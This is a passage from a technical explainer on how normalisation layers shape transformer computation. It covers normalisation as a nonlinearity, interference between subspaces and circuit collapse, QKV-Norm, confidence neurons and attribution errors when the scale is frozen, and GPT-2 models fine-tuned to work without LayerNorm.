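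The shift has to be the right size. Adding (0.5, 0) and then normalising returns (−1, 0) to where it was, so the extremes stay apart. Adding (20, 0) and then normalising moves every point to within 3° of (1, 0), where the sphere is almost flat and normalisation is nearly linear.

Ni and colleagues make the second effect precise by appending a constant coordinate M to a vector t. RMSNorm then multiplies t by 1/√(1 + ‖t‖²/M²), apart from a fixed factor. This multiplier is 0.71 when M equals ‖t‖, but when M is ten times ‖t‖, it is 0.995 and hardly varies between inputs. They use this to prove that if RMSNorm is added next to the activation function of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, one extra neuron is enough to approximate the original network as closely as desired.

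A transformer performs the same kind of operation whenever a layer adds its contribution v to the stream h and the next layer receives N(h + v). If v is the same for every token, this is exactly a shift followed by normalisation. The block can then compute through normalisation, using an effect of v that isn't visible in the dot products of v with later weight vectors.

If all tokens have stream vectors of length r, adding the same contribution v to each and normalising can stretch the sphere but cannot fold it when v is shorter than r. Folding sends two different directions to the same point, which happens only if −v lies on the straight line through the two stream vectors, outside the segment between them. Every such point is further than r from the origin. Contributions that differ between tokens can merge directions more easily, but short ones can merge only nearby directions. A contribution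 with 30 per cent of the stream's length turns a stream vector by at most about 17°, so two vectors that start opposite each other stay at least 145° apart.

Massive activations are the clearest example in trained models of an added vector long enough to merge distant directions. But they are a crude form of folding, because they erase most of the differences between the affected tokens.

### Networks whose only nonlinearity is normalisation

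Winsor trained small networks that alternated linear maps and normalisation, with no other activation function. One with three neurons per layer separated two interlocking spirals. A deeper one learned to classify points on a sphere divided into eight parts, with adjacent parts in opposite classes. Winsor says such a network can also classify MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, prove more general results. Their introductory example is XOR, in which (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class and (0, 1) and (1, 0) to the other, so no straight line separates them. A single normalisation solves it:

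1. Rotate the points by 45°, so that the first class lies on the vertical axis and the second at horizontal positions ±0.71.
2. Set every point's height to 0.5, which merges the two points of the first class at (0, 0.5).
3. Normalise to length one. The first class moves to height 1 and the second to height 0.58.

A threshold on the height now separates the classes. The same method works for any m samples with two classes. It first projects the samples onto distinct points of a horizontal line. It then takes the leftmost point and the next one with the same label, shifts the line until they are equally far from the vertical axis, and raises it by that distance. Normalising puts both points at the same height, so keeping only the height merges them. Repeating this leaves one point per class. Each step uses one normalisation and reduces the number of distinct points by at least one, so a network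 with three neurons per layer needs at most about m normalisation layers. With more than two classes, a step could merge points with different labels, but an additional normalisation prevents this, and the depth stays below 2m.

Ni and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with randomly assigned labels. The best linear classifier fitted 18.5 per cent of the training images, while a network with LayerNorm as its only nonlinearity fitted 55.9 per cent. On the real labels, an image network without ReLU reached a test accuracy of 62.9 per cent with LayerNorm and 39.3 per cent with batch normalisation, which applies a fixed affine map after training. *The Affine Divergence* (2025) also found that networks without an explicit activation function performed poorly with no normalisation or batch normalisation, and better with other kinds.

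These results depend on depth, because a single normalisation can't do much however wide it is. Along a straight line of inputs with position x, a linear readout of the normalised vector has the form

(px + q)/√(ax² + bx + c) + e.

Ni, Guo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parallel Layer Normalization for Universal Approximation* that a network with one LayerNorm between two affine layers cannot approximate cos(πx) at any width. The derivative of the network's output has a numerator that is linear in x, so the output changes direction at most once, as in the fold. Splitting the coordinates into many small groups and normalising each group separately removes this limit.

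Transformers normalise the whole stream at once, so they get one bend per normalisation layer. GPT-2 XL has 97 of these layers, two in each block and one at the end. For a three-neuron network of that depth, the 2024 theorem guarantees only that the network can label some set of 99 points in every possible way. Wider networks may do much better, and Ni and colleagues call their bounds very loose, but the theory doesn't establish that normalisation could replace the MLP nonlinearity in a language model.

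### Evidence from trained language models

Two experiments removed the MLP nonlinearity from language models and left the normalisation in place. Jha and Reagen (2024), in *AERO*, trained GPT-2 small on computer code without an activation function in its MLP layers, and perplexity was about 26 per cent higher than with GELU. Sun and colleagues replaced each MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a single linear layer, and perplexity rose 24 per cent, from 10.1 to 12.5. Both models still predicted text fairly well, but attention is nonlinear too, so we can't tell from these experiments how much of the remaining ability came from normalisation. When Jha and Reagen also removed LayerNorm, training collapsed because of numerical instability, so the collapse doesn't measure lost capacity.

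More direct evidence comes from Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*. They studied coordinates that are unusually large for most tokens, unlike massive activations, which affect only a few tokens. Their hypothesis is that models use these outliers to rescale everything else. If the outlier has size a and the remaining coordinates together have length s, RMSNorm gives the remaining coordinates a length of

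√d · s/√(s² + a²).

With a = 3s, this is 32 per cent of √d. Training also gives the outlier coordinates very small gains, such as 0.006 where the average is about 1, so the outlier itself adds almost nothing to the next layer's input. The full vector still lies on the sphere, but the part that affects the neurons is shorter. A neuron with a negative bias can therefore switch off even though that part's direction is unchanged.

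Qiu and colleagues tested this by training 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens. Some used gated attention, which scales attention outputs explicitly:

| Model | Largest value in the stream | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary attention, values clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary attention, tanh-like function instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
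| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and a gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With ordinary attention, clipping at 100 or below made training diverge. The last row is the strongest support for the hypothesis, because the outliers shrank once the model had another way to rescale its input, and the loss improved slightly. The tanh result is weaker evidence, because that model trained only at a much lower learning rate, and a comparable model trained by Sun and colleagues matched ordinary normalisation.

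Rescaling also differs from folding. If an outlier has about the same large value for every token, it acts like the constant M in the 2026 proof and makes normalisation closer to linear. It contributes to a token-specific computation only if its size relative to the other coordinates varies between tokens. Qiu and colleagues show that the outliers matter for training, but they don't show that models use them to fold data.

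Normalisation layers may also differ in how nonlinear they are in practice. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) plotted LayerNorm outputs against inputs in trained vision, speech and image-generation models. The curves were closer to straight lines in earlier layers, though none of the plotted models were language models.

*You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) reported removing all LayerNorm from GPT-2 small, and *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reported the same for models up to GPT-2 XL. Most of what these models compute through normalisation must therefore be replaceable. In the original models, though, confidence neurons in the last MLP layer rely mainly on the final normalisation scale to change how spread out the prediction is.

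## An arithmetic model: separate pieces of information sharing one scale

Normalisation divides the whole stream vector by one number, so an unrelated feature can switch off an MLP neuron or change what an attention head reads. Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, worked out how a model would have to arrange its stream vectors to prevent this interference. They then trained small models to add numbers and measured how sensitive the models were to it.

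### How one reading depends on the rest of the vector

Their starting point is the circuit, a group of attention heads and neurons that carry out a computation in steps. A well-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" occurred earlier and the current word is "Harry", the circuit predicts "Potter". It does this in two steps:

1. At every token, an early head uses position to find the token just before, and copies that token's identity into the stream.
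2. At the second "Harry", a later head looks for a token whose recorded predecessor is "Harry". It finds "Potter" and copies that as the prediction.

The first step depends on position, and the second on the identity of the previous token. Menary and colleagues call the part of the stream that holds one such kind of information a semantic subspace if it is independent and can determine a head's attention scores by itself. There is some evidence that heads use small subspaces. *Talking Heads* (2024) found heads that communicate through only one or two dimensions when the signal enters a later head's queries or values, but not when it enters the keys. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports weak evidence that the heads of one layer read from distinct subspaces.

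Write the stream vector as a sum of components, x = x_pos + x_type + …, one for each kind of information. If the components lie in linearly independent subspaces, some matrix P extracts the position exactly, so that Px = x_pos. But a Pre-Norm layer receives the normalised vector, and the same matrix then gives

P(x/‖x‖) = x_pos/‖x‖,

leaving out the constant factor √d. The numerator contains only the position, but the denominator depends on every component.

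Suppose the position component has length 3. If a perpendicular component has length 4, the whole vector has length 5 and the head reads the position at a strength of 3/5, or 0.60. If the perpendicular component has length 1 instead, the whole vector has length √10 and the reading is 3/√10, or about 0.95. The second reading is 58 per cent stronger, although the position component hasn't changed.

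The reading changes in strength but not direction. As with query and key lengths, changing the strength for the current token doesn't change the order of the scores, but changing it for the tokens being attended to can change which one scores highest. Suppose two tokens have position components of length 3. The first token's position component points exactly along the direction the head matches against, and its other component has length 4. The second token's position component is 45° off, and its other component has length 1. After normalisation, the first token scores 0.60 and the second scores 0.95 × cos 45°, or 0.67, so the worse match scores higher. Without normalisation, the first would have scored 3 and the second 2.12.

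### Fixed lengths and right angles

For the readings to be independent, the length of the whole vector must not depend on what the components contain. Take two components a and b that vary independently. A head that reads only a needs ‖a + b‖ to be unaffected by b, and a head that reads only b needs it to be unaffected by a. The length must therefore be the same for every combination:

‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b = C.

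Suppose each component averages to zero over its possible values. Averaging the equation over b then removes the last term on the left and leaves ‖a‖² equal to a constant, so a always has the same length. By the same argument, so does b. The dot product a·b is then constant too, and since its average is zero, it is always zero. Each component therefore lies on its own sphere, and the spheres occupy mutually perpendicular subspaces.

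Menary and colleagues derive this condition without assuming zero averages. They argue that each term must be constant separately because the terms depend on different variables. That step is slightly too strong, because a fixed part of b can compensate for changes in the length of a. But reassigning the fixed parts between the components always gives perpendicular spheres again, so the condition still holds.

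If a model satisfied the condition exactly, the whole stream vector would have the same length for every token, so the sphere approximation would lose no information by ignoring length.

Fixing the length of a component removes one degree of freedom. A three-dimensional component of fixed length can vary only over the surface of a sphere, where two numbers, like latitude and longitude, specify its position. With RMSNorm, d dimensions divided into s subspaces therefore leave d − s degrees of freedom. LayerNorm leaves one fewer, because it also removes the all-ones direction. Five dimensions can hold a sphere and a circle, but not two spheres, which would need six.

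A fixed length restricts one-dimensional features the most, because it leaves just two values, c and −c, so such a feature could not vary in strength. A model could avoid this by using a second dimension and writing a strength t between 0 and 1 as the pair (t, √(1 − t²)), which always has length 1. Sinusoidal position encodings, which the addition models start from, also have constant length. Each frequency contributes a cosine and a sine, so the encoding moves around a set of circles as the position changes.

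### More features than dimensions

A d-dimensional space contains at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Models are thought to store many more than d features by giving them nearly perpendicular directions, an arrangement called superposition. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) describes the stream as carrying many millions of such channels. Some pairs of features must then overlap, so the condition cannot hold exactly. Most features are also absent from most tokens, where their components are zero, so these components have no fixed length.

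How much this matters depends on how much the length changes. When 100 features of equal length point in random directions in 1,600 dimensions, their overlaps make the length of their sum vary by about 1.8 per cent from one set of features to another. If a token has 110 perpendicular features instead of 100, its vector is 5 per cent longer, and a head reads each feature about 5 per cent more weakly. Changes in the number of active features can therefore easily matter more than overlaps between them. Most tokens in language models have vectors of similar length, which suggests that these errors are usually moderate.

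Massive activations are the extreme case and can reduce every other reading to about 7 per cent of its normal strength.

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured how close to perpendicular two broad components of the stream are, one for position and one for text. They averaged stream vectors over many texts to get a component for each position, and over positions to get one for each text. The average cosine between the two kinds was about 0.04 to 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2. Treating them as perpendicular is therefore a good approximation in GPT-2 and a rougher one in Llama 2, although position also makes up a much smaller part of Llama 2's vectors.

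Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on sequences generated jointly by five independent hidden processes. Each combination of outputs appeared as a single token, so the models had to learn to separate the five processes. After training, the dimensions of the subspaces for the separate processes added up to 14, while the union of the subspaces had 12. The two numbers would have been equal if the subspaces had been exactly perpendicular.

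This supports the right angles but not the fixed lengths. For three of the processes, the patterns that Shai and colleagues recovered from the stream are fractals inside a triangle, with points at different distances from the centre. Normalisation may not be the reason for the right angles either, because recurrent networks, an older design, also tended to represent the processes separately instead of storing every combination.

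### Circuit collapse

When the condition fails, changes in length unrelated to a head's task act like noise on its keys. Menary and colleagues call it circuit collapse when this noise makes a sharply focused head switch to a different token. For example, an induction circuit would collapse if the head that should find the previous token selected another one.

Suppose a head gives its selected token a score of s₁ and another token a lower score of s₂, both positive. Noise changes the lengths of the two keys by the fractions κ₁ and κ₂, which multiplies the scores by 1 + κ₁ and 1 + κ₂. The second token overtakes the first when

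s₁/s₂ < (1 + κ₂)/(1 + κ₁).

Noise in the query alone cannot cause a switch. If both scores are negative, the inequality reverses, because lengthening a key then lowers its score.

A wider angle between two keys makes a head less likely to switch from one to the other when their lengths change. If the keys have the same length, the first lies along the query and the second is 20° away, then s₁/s₂ is 1/cos 20°, or 1.064. The head switches once the second key becomes more than 6.4 per cent longer than the first. At 60° the second key would have to be more than twice as long. Sharper attention doesn't help, because multiplying all the scores by ten concentrates the attention but leaves s₁/s₂ unchanged.

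Below the threshold, a focused head is very stable because nearly all its attention weight stays on the selected token, but noise in that token's message still passes straight into the stream. A head that spreads its attention has no threshold, so small changes in its keys alter its output gradually, though their effects partly cancel if the changes are unrelated to the messages.

### Lengths and noise in the addition models

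A typical problem in the experiments was 453+16+17−N846, where N marks a negative number. The main model had 10 blocks, a 512-dimensional stream and 12 heads per layer. It processed the text one character at a time and got 91.4 per cent of the answer characters right on problems like those in training. Most of its mistakes were in the last digits. For the problem above, it answered 1339 instead of 1332.

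Menary and colleagues first measured the lengths of the stream vectors that heads attend to. They weighted each vector by the attention it received, compared its length with the median for that head, and left out the token that begins every sequence. In the main model, 90 per cent of the attended lengths were within ±20 per cent of the median. If the lengths follow a Gaussian distribution, the relative spread is about 12 per cent, close to the figures for generated tokens in most instruction-tuned language models. The corresponding range was roughly ±30 per cent in two variants of the model, one with 8 blocks and one with 12 blocks and a 1,024-dimensional stream.

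They next tested the model's sensitivity to noise by multiplying the lengths of its queries, keys and messages by random factors. With 1 per cent noise in all layers at once, accuracy fell by roughly 10 per cent or more, and by roughly 20 per cent or more in the 8-block variant.

A model whose vectors naturally vary in length by ±20 per cent cannot tolerate 1 per cent added noise because the added noise is unpredictable. The natural variation was present during training, so the weights can allow for whatever is regular in it. The natural spread is therefore at most an upper bound on the interference in this model.

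The noise reduced accuracy mainly through its effect on heads with spread-out attention. When Menary and colleagues perturbed only the queries and keys of focused heads, those with at least 95 per cent of their weight on one token, accuracy hardly changed at noise levels of a few per cent. This agrees with the theory, but it may also be because unfocused heads are more common or more important. Errors from early layers also accumulate in later ones.

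To measure circuit collapse without that accumulation, they added noise to each layer separately. In the main model, 1 per cent of focused attention patterns switched to another token at a noise level of 11 per cent. Counting only cases where the new pattern was also focused raised the required level to 17 per cent. The 8-block and 12-block variants were less stable, reaching a 1 per cent collapse rate at noise levels of 7.5 and 5.5 per cent respectively. The 12-block model also had a harder task and got only 57 per cent of characters right, so the difference might not be due to its size.

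These results show how the models respond to noise of a given size, but not how much interference occurs in them. Menary and colleagues state that they did not directly observe independent subspaces or interference. Their noise was independent between heads, whereas a real normalisation scale multiplies a token's queries, keys and values by the same factor in every head of a layer. The models were small and did a single task, so the percentages may not carry over to language models.

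### Normalising after the linear maps

Interference arises because the model normalises before a head extracts the part it needs. QKV-Norm instead applies the linear maps to the raw stream and then normalises each query, key and value. In the earlier example, the head extracts the position component of length 3 and divides it by its own length, so the reading is 1 whether the other component has length 4 or 1.

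The subspaces then only need to be linearly independent, so they can meet at any angle and hold vectors of any length. The head still loses one degree of freedom per subspace, because a position component of length 6 would also read as 1. The MLP layers in these models still read the whole stream through one scale, so QKV-Norm removes the interference only from attention.

One would expect models with QKV-Norm to keep less uniform stream lengths, and Menary and colleagues did find a wider spread, although the difference was smaller in the 8-block variant. The accuracy results were less favourable to QKV-Norm:

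| Numbers in each problem | Pre-Norm | QKV-Norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 or 6, as in training | 91.4% | 91.0% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 66.7% | 46.8% |

The two designs did about equally well on familiar problems, but QKV-Norm was 20 percentage points worse on the longest problems. Removing the interference evidently didn't make this model generalise better. One possible reason for the gap is that the Pre-Norm model often used sharply focused attention, while the QKV-Norm model rarely did. The statistical errors in the paper are below 0.1 points, but they reflect only the number of test problems, and a second training run with a different random seed could differ by more.

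### Tests in language models

Two later studies used QKV-Norm in language models, mainly to make training more stable. In *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024), Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues trained models with 830 million parameters. QKV-Norm lowered perplexity from 11.19 to 10.85 and allowed a learning rate 1.5 times as high as QK-Norm did. But QK-Norm reached a perplexity of 10.84, so normalising the values as well did not improve prediction.

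*HybridNorm* (Zhuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared several normalisation arrangements in models with 550 million parameters. Perplexity on web text was 20.30 for Pre-Norm, 20.22 with QK-Norm added, and 19.96 for QKV-Norm, so most of the gain came from normalising the values. The gain was fairly small, though, given that changing only the initial weights moved the Pre-Norm result by 0.2.

Zhuo and colleagues also tried QKV-Norm with the input normalisation left in place, and got 19.97. This near-identical result is expected algebraically, because normalising a query, key or value removes any factor that multiplied the whole input. An RMSNorm before the linear map therefore contributes only its gain, which the map can absorb.

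Neither study tested for interference. Better perplexity could come from better-behaved gradients, as Zhuo and colleagues propose. A direct test would change a part of the stream that a head does not read, let the normalisation scale change with it, and check whether the head's attention changes.

The same algebra narrows down where interference can occur in current models. In Qwen3 and Gemma 3, QK-Norm within each head removes the shared scale from the attention scores and leaves it only in the values. In OLMo 2, QK-Norm spans all the heads, so the length of one head's key can still affect another head's attention scores.

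## GPT-2 with normalisation removed: confidence neurons and attribution errors

One normalisation scale divides the whole stream vector, so removing any component changes how strongly the next layer reads all the others. Interpretability researchers usually avoid this complication by freezing the scale, which means they record its value in one run of the model and treat it as a constant. This makes the normalisation a linear map. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that act mainly through the scale, so freezing it hides most of their effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, by Luca Baroni and colleagues, describes GPT-2 models that they retrained until every scale was actually constant.

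### Methods that freeze the scale

Direct logit attribution divides a token's logits between the parts of the model that produced them. Let r be the stream vector after the last block and σ the scale of the final normalisation. Everything else in that normalisation is linear and can go into the unembedding matrix W_U, so the logits are W_U r/σ plus a constant. The vector r is a sum of components c₁, c₂ and so on, which gives

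W_U r/σ = W_U c₁/σ + W_U c₂/σ + …

Direct logit attribution assigns component cᵢ the term W_U cᵢ/σ. A component can be the contribution of a whole layer, a single head or a single neuron.

In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, one that leads to the right answer and an altered one that doesn't. The researcher then repeats the altered run with one internal vector replaced by its value from the first prompt's run, and measures how far the output moves towards the right answer. Each vector tested needs its own run.

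Attribution patching estimates all these results at once. If f is the measure of the output, a is the vector in the altered run and a* is its value in the other run, the estimate is

∇f(a)·(a* − a).

This is the change that would follow if the output depended linearly on the vector. Computing it takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many vectors the researcher tests. Researchers sometimes freeze the scale here too, so that the gradient excludes the effect of changes in the scale.

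Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace one prediction back through the features that led to it. The method replaces the MLP layers with a substitute whose units are easier to interpret, and fixes the attention weights and normalisation scales at their recorded values. Each feature's input is then a linear function of the earlier features, and the graph's edges are the terms of that function.

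### What a frozen scale leaves out

The stream vector (3, 4) is the sum of two components, (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its length is 5, so normalising it to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). With the scale frozen at 5, the component (0, 4) contributes (0, 0.8) to this output and has no effect on the first coordinate. But if we remove that component, the stream becomes (3, 0) and normalises to (1, 0), so the first coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1.0.

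The direct effect of a component takes this into account. It is the change in the logits when a researcher removes the component from the final vector and recomputes the scale:

direct effect of c = W_U r/σ(r) − W_U (r − c)/σ(r − c).

The effect is "direct" because it leaves out any change in how later layers respond to c. In the example, the direct effect of (0, 4) on the first coordinate is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

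Frozen-scale attributions have the advantage of adding up to the true value. The two components contribute 0.6 and 0 to the first coordinate, which is 0.6, while their direct effects of 0.6 and −0.4 add up to 0.2. Direct logit attribution therefore splits a sum correctly, but it does not reliably predict what would happen if one of the parts were removed.

A gradient that includes the change in scale gives a different error. Removing (0, 4) actually gives an output of (1, 0). A frozen scale predicts (0.6, 0), while the gradient predicts about (0.98, 0.51), which is close in the first coordinate but far off in the second.

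In a real model, a single head changes the length of the final vector much less than this, but the error can still be large compared with the head's own effect. Suppose a token's logit is 15 and a head contributes 0.3 of it when the normalisation scale is frozen. If removing the head's output shortens the final vector by 1 per cent, normalisation scales the remaining 14.7 up to 14.85. The logit therefore falls by 0.15, half the 0.3 that direct logit attribution gives.

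Baroni and colleagues measured the attribution error for every attention head in GPT-2 small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average difference between the attribution and the direct effect by the average size of the direct effect, and got 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 66 per cent. Some of this error may be harmless, because if all the logits share a large common part, a change of scale alters that part too, but the softmax cancels it. Measuring the difference between two tokens' logits would exclude the common part.

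### Confidence neurons

If the unembedding in the two-dimensional example uses only the first coordinate, the component (0, 4) adds nothing to any token's logit but multiplies every logit by 0.6. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2.4, 1.2 and 0. The tokens keep their order, but the top token's probability falls from 87 to 72 per cent. The entropy of the prediction, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats (units based on the natural logarithm).

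Confidence neurons, also called entropy neurons, are in the last MLP layer and write long vectors in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero. This makes the final residual vector longer, so normalisation divides it by a larger scale and all the logits shrink together.

Earlier work on GPT-2 had noticed these neurons without establishing how they act. Stolfo and colleagues looked for them in the last layer of GPT-2 small by comparing two properties of each neuron's output vector w, which is the vector that the neuron adds to the stream per unit of activation. One was the length of w. The other was how much the cosine between w and the unembedding vector u_t varies across the tokens t of the vocabulary:

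LogitVar(w) = variance over t of (u_t·w)/(‖u_t‖‖w‖).

A low LogitVar means that the neuron adds roughly the same amount to every logit, which hardly affects the probabilities. A few neurons had a very low LogitVar but an unusually long output vector. Weight decay tends to shrink such vectors, so it would be odd for them to keep their length if the neurons did nothing.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the neurons act through the scale by replacing a neuron's activation with its average over a dataset and measuring the average absolute change in the model's loss. They did this once with the scale free to change, which gives the total effect, and once with the scale frozen. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. They differed substantially for six confidence neurons, and freezing the scale removed most of the effect for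 some of them.

The existence of such directions is surprising, because the unembedding of GPT-2 small maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits and so could use every direction of the stream. Stolfo and colleagues applied a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how strongly the matrix stretches them. The stretching factors dropped sharply to almost zero at about the 755th direction. The unembedding therefore has an effective null space of about a dozen directions, and all six neurons wrote almost entirely into it. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the bottom 12 directions also acted most through the scale.

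Llama 2 7B has a similar group of neurons, although it uses RMSNorm. For this model, Stolfo and colleagues treated the bottom 40 of the 4,096 directions as the null space. Fixing one of these neurons at its average value changed the entropy of the prediction a lot but rarely changed which token was most likely. They report broadly consistent results for GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B.

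A confidence neuron's effect depends on how much of the residual stream already lies in the null space. Adding 0.5 to the second, unread coordinate of the vector (3, 0) lowers the normalised first coordinate by 1.4 per cent, but the same addition to (3, 4) lowers it by 7.5 per cent. If the stream has no component in the null space, a neuron would have to add one 48 per cent as long as the rest of the stream to shrink the logits by a tenth. A standing component makes the scale easier to adjust, and a neuron can also shorten that component to enlarge the logits.

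### What the neurons do on real text

The strongest confidence neuron in GPT-2 small acts as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average value and measured the change in each token's loss. Without the cap, the loss was slightly higher on tokens that the model predicted correctly and much lower on some that it got wrong with high confidence. In one example, the model assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", which was wrong. The neuron was active there and limited the loss.

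Repeated text gives a clearer test, because a model's predictions become very confident when text repeats. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100 tokens of web text once and, during the second half, capped individual neurons at their average activation from the first half. Capping the strongest neuron reduced the entropy by up to 70 per cent, but capping two of the others raised it slightly.

This neuron responds to induction heads, the later heads of the induction circuit. When Stolfo and colleagues forced one of these heads to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell considerably. Disabling two more as well brought the activation close to its level in the first half. The neuron is therefore part of a circuit that starts in the middle of the network, rather than the constant offset that earlier researchers had suggested.

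Some neurons affect confidence without depending on normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the log of its frequency. These neurons change the logits directly, so direct logit attribution can detect them.

Confidence neurons are a counterexample to freezing the normalisation scale, but they are consistent with treating the final vector as a point on a sphere. A confidence neuron turns that vector towards the unembedding's null space, so the part that affects the logits becomes a smaller share of the vector. The stream's length before the last MLP layer's output is added still matters, because the same neuron output lowers confidence more when the stream is short.

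### Removing LayerNorm by fine-tuning

Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation σ in each LayerNorm with a fixed number σ̄, the average over many tokens:

x ↦ γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**)/σ̄ + β.

This is an affine map, so a researcher can fold all of it into the neighbouring weights and delete the layer. Replacing every scale at once damages GPT-2 beyond repair, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. After each replacement, they trained for a few steps to let the loss recover.

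GPT-2 has one LayerNorm before each attention layer, but they split it in two, one copy for the queries and keys and another for the values. GPT-2 XL then has 145 normalisations. The schedule went through them in order:

1. From step 50, it removed the normalisation before one MLP layer every four steps, from the first block to the last.
2. From step 242, it did the same for the queries and keys.
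3. From step 434, it removed one value normalisation every six steps.
4. At step 722, it removed the final normalisation, and fine-tuning continued to step 800.

Removing the normalisations before the MLP layers caused the largest jumps in loss, but gradients exploded most often while the value normalisations were being removed. The value normalisations always needed gaps between removals, whereas some runs removed the MLP normalisations, or the query and key normalisations, from all blocks at once. A likely cause is the first token, an attention sink with an unusually long stream vector. Once its message is no longer normalised, that extra length can spread to every token that attends to it.

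Large differences in length between tokens made training unstable, so Baroni and colleagues added an auxiliary loss at the final normalisation:

λ × average over all tokens of (σ_token − σ̂)².

The target σ̂ is the average scale in the current batch, excluding the first position and end-of-text tokens. The penalty, with λ between 0.01 and 0.1, pushes all token vectors towards the same length. An earlier protocol without it worked for GPT-2 small but did not work on larger models. The final protocol is still somewhat fragile, and some runs failed with a loss that never recovered.

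GPT-2 XL needed about 413 million tokens of fine-tuning and GPT-2 small about 157 million, so a model with roughly 12 times as many parameters needed 2.6 times as much data. Four models from one family are too few to establish a scaling law, but in these models the data required did not rise in proportion to size.

### How well the LN-free models predict text

Fine-tuning by itself changes a model, so Baroni and colleagues also trained a control version of each model for the same number of steps, with LayerNorm left in place and no auxiliary loss. They tested all versions on OpenWebText, on the Pile (a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents), and on a filtered Pile that excludes sequences with tokens missing from OpenWebText, such as tabs and control characters.

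The table gives the loss of each LN-free model minus that of the control or the original. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to about 10 per cent higher perplexity.

| Model | OpenWebText, against control | Filtered Pile, against control | Filtered Pile, against original | Full Pile, against original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.03 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
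| GPT-2 large | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.22 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.03 | +0.02 | +0.03 | +127.8 |

On OpenWebText, all four LN-free models had a lower loss than the originals because they had just been trained on that kind of text. The control is the fairer comparison, and the differences from it are small throughout. Longer fine-tuning did not remove the gap, so normalisation seems to provide a small benefit that the retrained weights can't replace.

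The figure of 127.8 for GPT-2 XL comes from three sequences out of 10,000. The median loss was 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01. One of the three sequences was a legal text, and the other two contained program code. In each, the first very large loss came at a form feed, tab or line break that followed another line break, a combination absent from the fine-tuning data. Later losses reached hundreds of thousands and, at worst, about 5 million.

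A normalised model cannot produce losses of this size. The loss on a token is at most the gap between its logit and the highest one, plus 10.8, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. In the original GPT-2 XL, the final vector has length √1600, or 40, before gain and bias. Ignoring the bias, a gap of 5 million would require two tokens' unembedding vectors, with the gain folded in, to be at least 125,000 apart. Without normalisation, nothing limits the length of the final vector. An unusually long vector gives the next layer a large input, which can make that layer's contribution longer still. This growth probably explains why the losses stayed enormous for the rest of the sequence after one unfamiliar token.

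The version for the ICLR conference in April 2026 has a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Its abstract gives the same increase of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL but draws a narrower conclusion. The 2025 preprint argued that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling", while the conference version concludes only that these models can perform comparably without it at inference, a claim that fits the evidence better.

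### Length and confidence after the removal

In the original GPT-2 medium, the length of the first token's vector rises from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In the LN-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, similar to the other tokens. The auxiliary loss encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without it. A constant scale that suits ordinary tokens would pass a vector of length 3,600 to the next layer at several times the usual length, which may be why fine-tuning shortens it.

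Attention sinks mostly survived the change. Baroni and colleagues found that the share of heads giving the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55.3 per cent in the original GPT-2 medium to 45.3 per cent in the LN-free model. This drop is much smaller than the drop in length, which agrees with the earlier finding that sinks do not require massive activations.

The confidence neurons, by contrast, stopped working completely. The same three neurons in GPT-2 medium had the longest output vectors relative to their LogitVar before and after the removal, and they still wrote mostly into the null space. In the original model, fixing them at their average activations lowered the entropy by just over 3 per cent and changed the loss by 0.1 per cent. In the LN-free model, fixing them changed neither the entropy nor the loss, because a vector in the null space cannot affect the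 logits when the scale is constant. The result strongly supports the mechanism that Stolfo and colleagues proposed, since the neurons kept their weights and lost only the normalisation.

The LN-free models also became overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the probability a model gives its predictions and how often they are right, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The preprint prints the first number as 0.0019, but the confidence interval beside it runs from 0.018 to 0.020.)

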